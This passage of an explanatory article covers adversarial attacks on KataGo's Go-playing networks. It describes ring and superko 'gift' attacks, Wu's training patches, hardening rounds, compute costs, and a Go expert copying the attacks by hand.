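The May 2023 network beat the original adversary even without search. *Early adversarial training* reports that after fine-tuning, the adversary won 188 of 400 games against this network at 4,096 visits. It still attacked rings, but built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. At 100,000 visits, the adversary won 7 of 40 games. With so few games, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

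By December 2023, kata1 had generated 3.3 times as much data since the patch began as it had by May. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May network and trained it for several months, regularly switching its opponent to KataGo's latest release. The resulting adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the extra months of training on ring positions had not made the network safe from a newly adapted opponent.

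This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original adversary varied it more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the patch left fewer ways to attack, so the adversary specialised in one that still worked.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. They hoped it would find a different kind of attack, and it did. The new attack depends on the games' rule against repetition, positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Without a rule against repetition, players could sometimes capture and recapture the same stones forever.

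The adversary first prepares a group that looks dead, with a single KataGo stone in a small pocket inside it. It then attacks as follows.

1. KataGo adds a second stone next to the first. This gains nothing, and the pair has only one liberty.
2. The adversary plays on that liberty and captures both stones.
3. The capturing stone now has only one liberty itself, so KataGo would like to capture it in return. That would leave one KataGo stone in the pocket and the rest of the board unchanged, exactly as it was before step 1. Superko forbids the move.
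4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to complete a second eye. The dead group is alive.

KataGo can escape if it has a threat to make elsewhere. Once the adversary answers it, the board has changed and the recapture becomes legal. The adversary therefore has to leave KataGo few threats.

*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, describes one game between KataGo and an adversary. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and did so several more times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, after which another such offer there would save the adversary's whole group. KataGo gave up the stones at move 344, and by move 347 the group had two eyes. The same thing happened on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by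 10.5 points.

The gift is an odd mistake because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves superko forbids. Even without superko, giving up the stones would not help KataGo. In the discussion under the researchers' post *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer called the mistake a blind spot of two or three moves in both policy and value. The network's predictions for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, but there a different order of moves makes them harmless, and the choice of superko rule almost never affects the result. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised from those cases.

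Training on rings gave KataGo no practice with this shape, but it probably didn't cause the weakness either. The gift adversary fails against older networks, yet Wu examined some of them and found that they misjudged its positions too. He thought the adversary was specialised in luring the December network into those positions.

### A new attack after the February 2024 additions

Tseng and colleagues told Wu about both attacks on the December network. The positions he added in February 2024 almost completely stopped those two adversaries from beating the May 2024 network.

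To attack the best-prepared patched network in these tests, Tseng and colleagues started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and fine-tuned it for 293 GPU-days. The new adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped the run to save computation.

The paper's introduction gives a higher win rate, 92%, for an adversary fine-tuned against KataGo's patched training run, but not the number of visits KataGo used. Since the adversaries win less often as KataGo searches more, the 92% probably comes from a setting below 4,096 visits.

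The new adversary's rings were larger and more oblong. In the first game shown in *Positional adversarial training*, the adversary laid out a wide inside group by move 63, then scattered stones around it for more than 50 moves while playing on the right. It began to surround KataGo's stones in earnest at about move 129. KataGo itself closed the ring at move 198. That move lost the group, which the adversary captured at move 233.

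These variations hardly matter to a human defender, who can capture the inside group before losing the ring. Tseng and colleagues write that someone who can beat one of the attacks can almost certainly beat them all. The network won 97% of its games against the earlier adversary but lost most games in which the ring was longer and wider, so it evidently had not learned such a general defense.

KataGo's developer offers an explanation in his comments under *Beyond the Board*. He says ordinary self-play explores capturing races between large groups fairly well, but too little of that knowledge carries over to rings. An adversary finds one or two kinds of ring that work and concentrates on them, since it gains little by looking for more. If he is right, the December adversary's narrow range of attacks was weak evidence that few vulnerabilities remained.

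### The cost of an attack

Training the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took 3,671 GPU-days: 2,223 for the original adversary, 1,155 to fine-tune it against the May 2023 network and 293 for the last step. Tseng and colleagues estimate that training the May 2024 network took 41,511 GPU-days, so the attack used about 9% as much compute. Both totals count all training from the beginning, and nearly all of KataGo's compute went into making it good at Go. Someone who already had the adversary fine-tuned against the May 2023 network would need only the last 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

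The patch itself took even less compute. By the paper's estimates, kata1 used between 15,000 and 20,000 GPU-days from the start of the ring training to May 2024. If 0.3% of that went to games seeded with rings, those games took around 50 GPU-days. This rough figure suggests that Wu's difficulty was knowing which rings to add, rather than finding the compute to train on known ones.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences they studied make attacks harder and more expensive. The win rates support the claim that attacks are harder. The original adversary won 97.3% of its games against the unpatched network when that network used 4,096 visits, and 72% even when it used ten million. The May 2024 network lost only 56% of its games while using fewer than 100,000 visits.

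Still, 65,536 visits is a lot of search for a network that Tseng and colleagues estimate to be superhuman at 64. As a baseline, they measured how quickly KataGo improves against a copy of itself as it gets more search and the copy does not. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copy.

The patch's effect on the compute needed to find an attack is harder to determine. The last fine-tuning run used the least compute of the three on rings, yet even against the December network, its adversary won 35% of games at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the December adversary. Tseng and colleagues attribute the earlier run's slow progress to its long series of training opponents and an unlucky choice of shape.

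The gift run is weak evidence in the other direction. Starting from the same early version, the original adversary needed about 2,060 more GPU-days to reach its 97.3% win rate. The gift adversary trained for 1,697 GPU-days and found only an attack that quickly becomes less effective above 1,024 visits. But these are single runs, and progress can be abrupt. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against deep search.

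### Wins by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original attack, studied the new adversaries' games and tried to beat the December 2023 network without computer help. His results varied considerably between attacks.

| Attack Pelrine copied | KataGo's visits in the game he won | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 | Several at 256 and 512 visits |
| Ring, from the December 2023 adversary | 512 | More than 20 |
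| Ring, from the May 2024 adversary | 4,096 | 2 |

He could set up the gift position easily, but with more search KataGo stopped giving away the stones. The attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to choose the gift, but not enough to find what follows. Pelrine and his colleagues think this balance becomes too hard for a person to arrange when KataGo searches more.

The December adversary's ring was the hardest to copy. Pelrine reproduced its shape many times, but KataGo detected the danger. In the game he won, he filled one of the ring's liberties at move 277 while also threatening to cut off a tail of stones attached to it. Connecting the tail would have lost the whole ring, so KataGo played elsewhere and let him take the tail. It could then have saved the ring by capturing part of his inside group, but it played elsewhere again. KataGo made the same critical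 mistake when given 4,096 visits. The adversary doesn't seem to use this trick, so Pelrine may have missed what makes its version work.

The larger ring was much simpler. He aimed for a big inside group, plenty of liberties for the stones around the ring, and an eye for the ring, and he won on his third attempt. One win per attack is weak evidence of how often a person could succeed. But the third win came against a network that had a year of ring training and was using 64 times the search it needs to be superhuman.

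### A heavier dose

By late 2023 about 14% of kata1's games started from custom positions, but only a small share of these positions involved rings. Tseng and colleagues devoted a much larger share of training games to countering attacks when they hardened a network themselves over nine rounds, with 18% of its games played against the latest adversary.

KataGo adapted quickly in each round. At 256 visits it soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, though rarely all of them. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the adversary's side took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Rings kept working for the adversary, which changed their size and position and the shape of the group inside. That group was very large in the second round and a tiny diamond of stones by the ninth.

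After its ninth round of training, the adversary won 59% of its games against the final hardened network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Hardening had therefore made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play and still left it vulnerable to attack.

The hardened network did better against adversaries that had not taken part in the earlier rounds. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes two. One gets KataGo to link parts of its ring with bamboo joints, pairs of stones that face each other across a gap. These connections are normally strong because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the owner can connect at the other. Here, each connection leaves the ring with fewer liberties, and the adversary wins by threatening the joints until it can capture the whole group. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The other adversary passes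 for its first few moves and then attacks a more conventional ring. Its win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range.

These two results, like those of the gift attack, are consistent with the hope that search can correct small errors in the network. Deeper search does not fully explain the adversaries' wins against KataGo at 512 visits, because these two and the gift adversary still won 13% to 29% of their games without searching. But the ninth-round adversary had also trained at no more than 512 visits, and its attack still worked at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attacks would keep working at higher visit counts.

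Matches between the two projects' networks and adversaries suggest that the heavier training defended against a wider range of attacks. The ninth-round adversary won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, though it had never trained against kata1's patched networks. The ring adversary that had trained against the December network won only 5% of its games against the hardened network.

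### Networks released since May 2024

The May 2024 network was the last of KataGo's 18-block series. That month kata1 also began releasing stronger 28-block networks. Tseng and colleagues did not test these because their modified version of KataGo could not run them without further engineering. The 2025 conference version of their paper reports the same experiments and adds no later network.

No published study appears to have trained an adversary against a KataGo network released after May 2024. Wu has kept adding positions since then, and the newer networks are larger, so they may well resist the attack that beat the May 2024 network. It is unknown whether they would resist an adversary trained against them.
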